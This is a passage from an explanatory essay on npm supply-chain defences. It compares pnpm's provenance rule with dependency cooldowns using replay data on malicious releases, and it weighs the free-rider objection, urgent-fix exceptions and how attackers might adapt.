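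The combined rule blocks more legitimate releases than pnpm's rule. Among 18,225 stable npm releases, it would have blocked 152, compared with 83 for pnpm's rule. The additional releases have evidence that names a new repository, for example because the project moved. Santos-Grueiro suggests that projects declare their permitted repositories at the registry. An attacker with the maintainer's account could edit the declaration, so he also wants registries to delay and publicly log any change to it.

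### How long a cooldown needs to be

A cooldown did much better in the replay than any rule about evidence. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The longest known time online was two and a half days, so Dependabot's three-day default would have kept out as many as a seven-day wait. These estimates are cautious because 20 of the removal times are upper limits.

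All five releases that might have outlasted a one-day cooldown came from packages whose earlier releases had provenance. pnpm's rule blocks those five, so a user with both measures would have avoided all 41 releases. However, in 157 of 588 repositories that combine a cooldown with an age limit on pnpm's rule, the age limit is equal to or shorter than the cooldown. By the time the cooldown allows a release, pnpm has stopped checking its evidence, so the rule does almost nothing.

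pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes a default cooldown of one day, but Santos-Grueiro found that under this default pnpm still installs a release less than a day old if no older one fits the request. pnpm does not make this exception when the user sets the cooldown explicitly.

William Woodruff had made a simpler count in November 2025. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes his estimate that a 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one. The exception was presumably the XZ Utils backdoor, which took about five weeks to find. Santos-Grueiro's sample has no such case because it includes only attacks that used stolen credentials. The two counts also share at least four attacks, so they don't independently confirm each other.

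Cooldowns look less effective in the census. Of the 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76% had an advisory within a day of publication and 83% within a week. Registries often remove malware before anyone writes the advisory, so a cooldown would probably have stopped a larger share. Still, people notice famous attacks on popular packages fastest, so the 12 incidents may make cooldowns look better than they are for obscure packages.

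### Who finds the malware

The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to be hacked first. If this is right, cooldowns move the harm to less careful users and would stop working if everyone adopted them.

Woodruff replied in a thread about the essay that carlana had started on the forum Lobsters. He agreed that waiting is free-riding, but on security companies paid to scan new packages, not on victims. Those companies would keep scanning even if every user waited. He cited the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM as cases where scanning found the malware.

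The axios attack supports him. Socket says its scanner flagged the extra package containing the malware at 00:05 UTC, within six minutes of its publication. According to Datadog Security Labs, the first malicious axios version, which delivered that package, appeared at 00:21. That was 16 minutes after Socket's scanner flagged the malware. npm did not remove the packages until 03:25, so for about three hours users without a cooldown were exposed to malware that a security company already knew about.

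LiteLLM is a poor example for his argument. FutureSearch, which had accidentally installed the malicious version, says it found the malware when a computer crashed. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources. The advisory quoted by Openwall (2026) credits FutureSearch's Callum McMahon as the reporter. Scanners may have found the malware too, but the credited report came from a victim, and better-written malware would not have crashed the computer.

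The objection is partly right. Scanners can find some malware before anyone installs it, but accidental victims have also reported attacks, and there would be fewer of them if everyone waited. The essay proposes that registries hold back every new release so that scanners can check it before any user gets it. gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, already offers this with a 48-hour delay. Woodruff thinks this kind of queue is the better design but expects registries to resist it, because their staff would have to decide which urgent fixes could skip the wait.

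### Urgent fixes and attackers who adapt

Like approved lists, cooldowns delay repairs. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, calls this the one argument against cooldowns. Dependabot and Renovate, another tool that proposes updates, therefore let security fixes skip the wait by default. According to PyPI, pip and uv users can set the delay to zero for a single installation.

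These exceptions depend on someone labelling the release as a security fix. Dependabot opens a security update only after an advisory appears, so it treats a fix published without one as an ordinary release and holds it back.

For many projects, a few more days would make little difference. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long Java projects took to adopt security releases. Projects with signs of using Dependabot's security updates took a median of 73.2 days. Those that had Dependabot propose every new version took 10.4 days. A seven-day wait would affect this second group more, since it could lengthen their delay by more than half. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how actively people maintain them.

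*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 64.3% of the general delays in popular repositories were exactly seven days. Warnings from a code-checking tool had prompted many of the projects to add a delay. The replay suggests that three days would give nearly the same protection against stolen credentials, with a shorter wait for urgent fixes.

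The attackers in all these results expected people to update quickly. insanitybit argues that attackers would change their methods if cooldowns became normal. An attacker could publish a malicious version, then report a real or invented flaw in the previous one, so that update tools quickly deliver the malware as a security fix. Malware could also stay dormant until the cooldown ended, unless a scanner found it in the code. Neither trick would have been worth the effort against the users in the replay, so the absence of these tricks from the record is weak evidence of how well a cooldown would work once most people had one.
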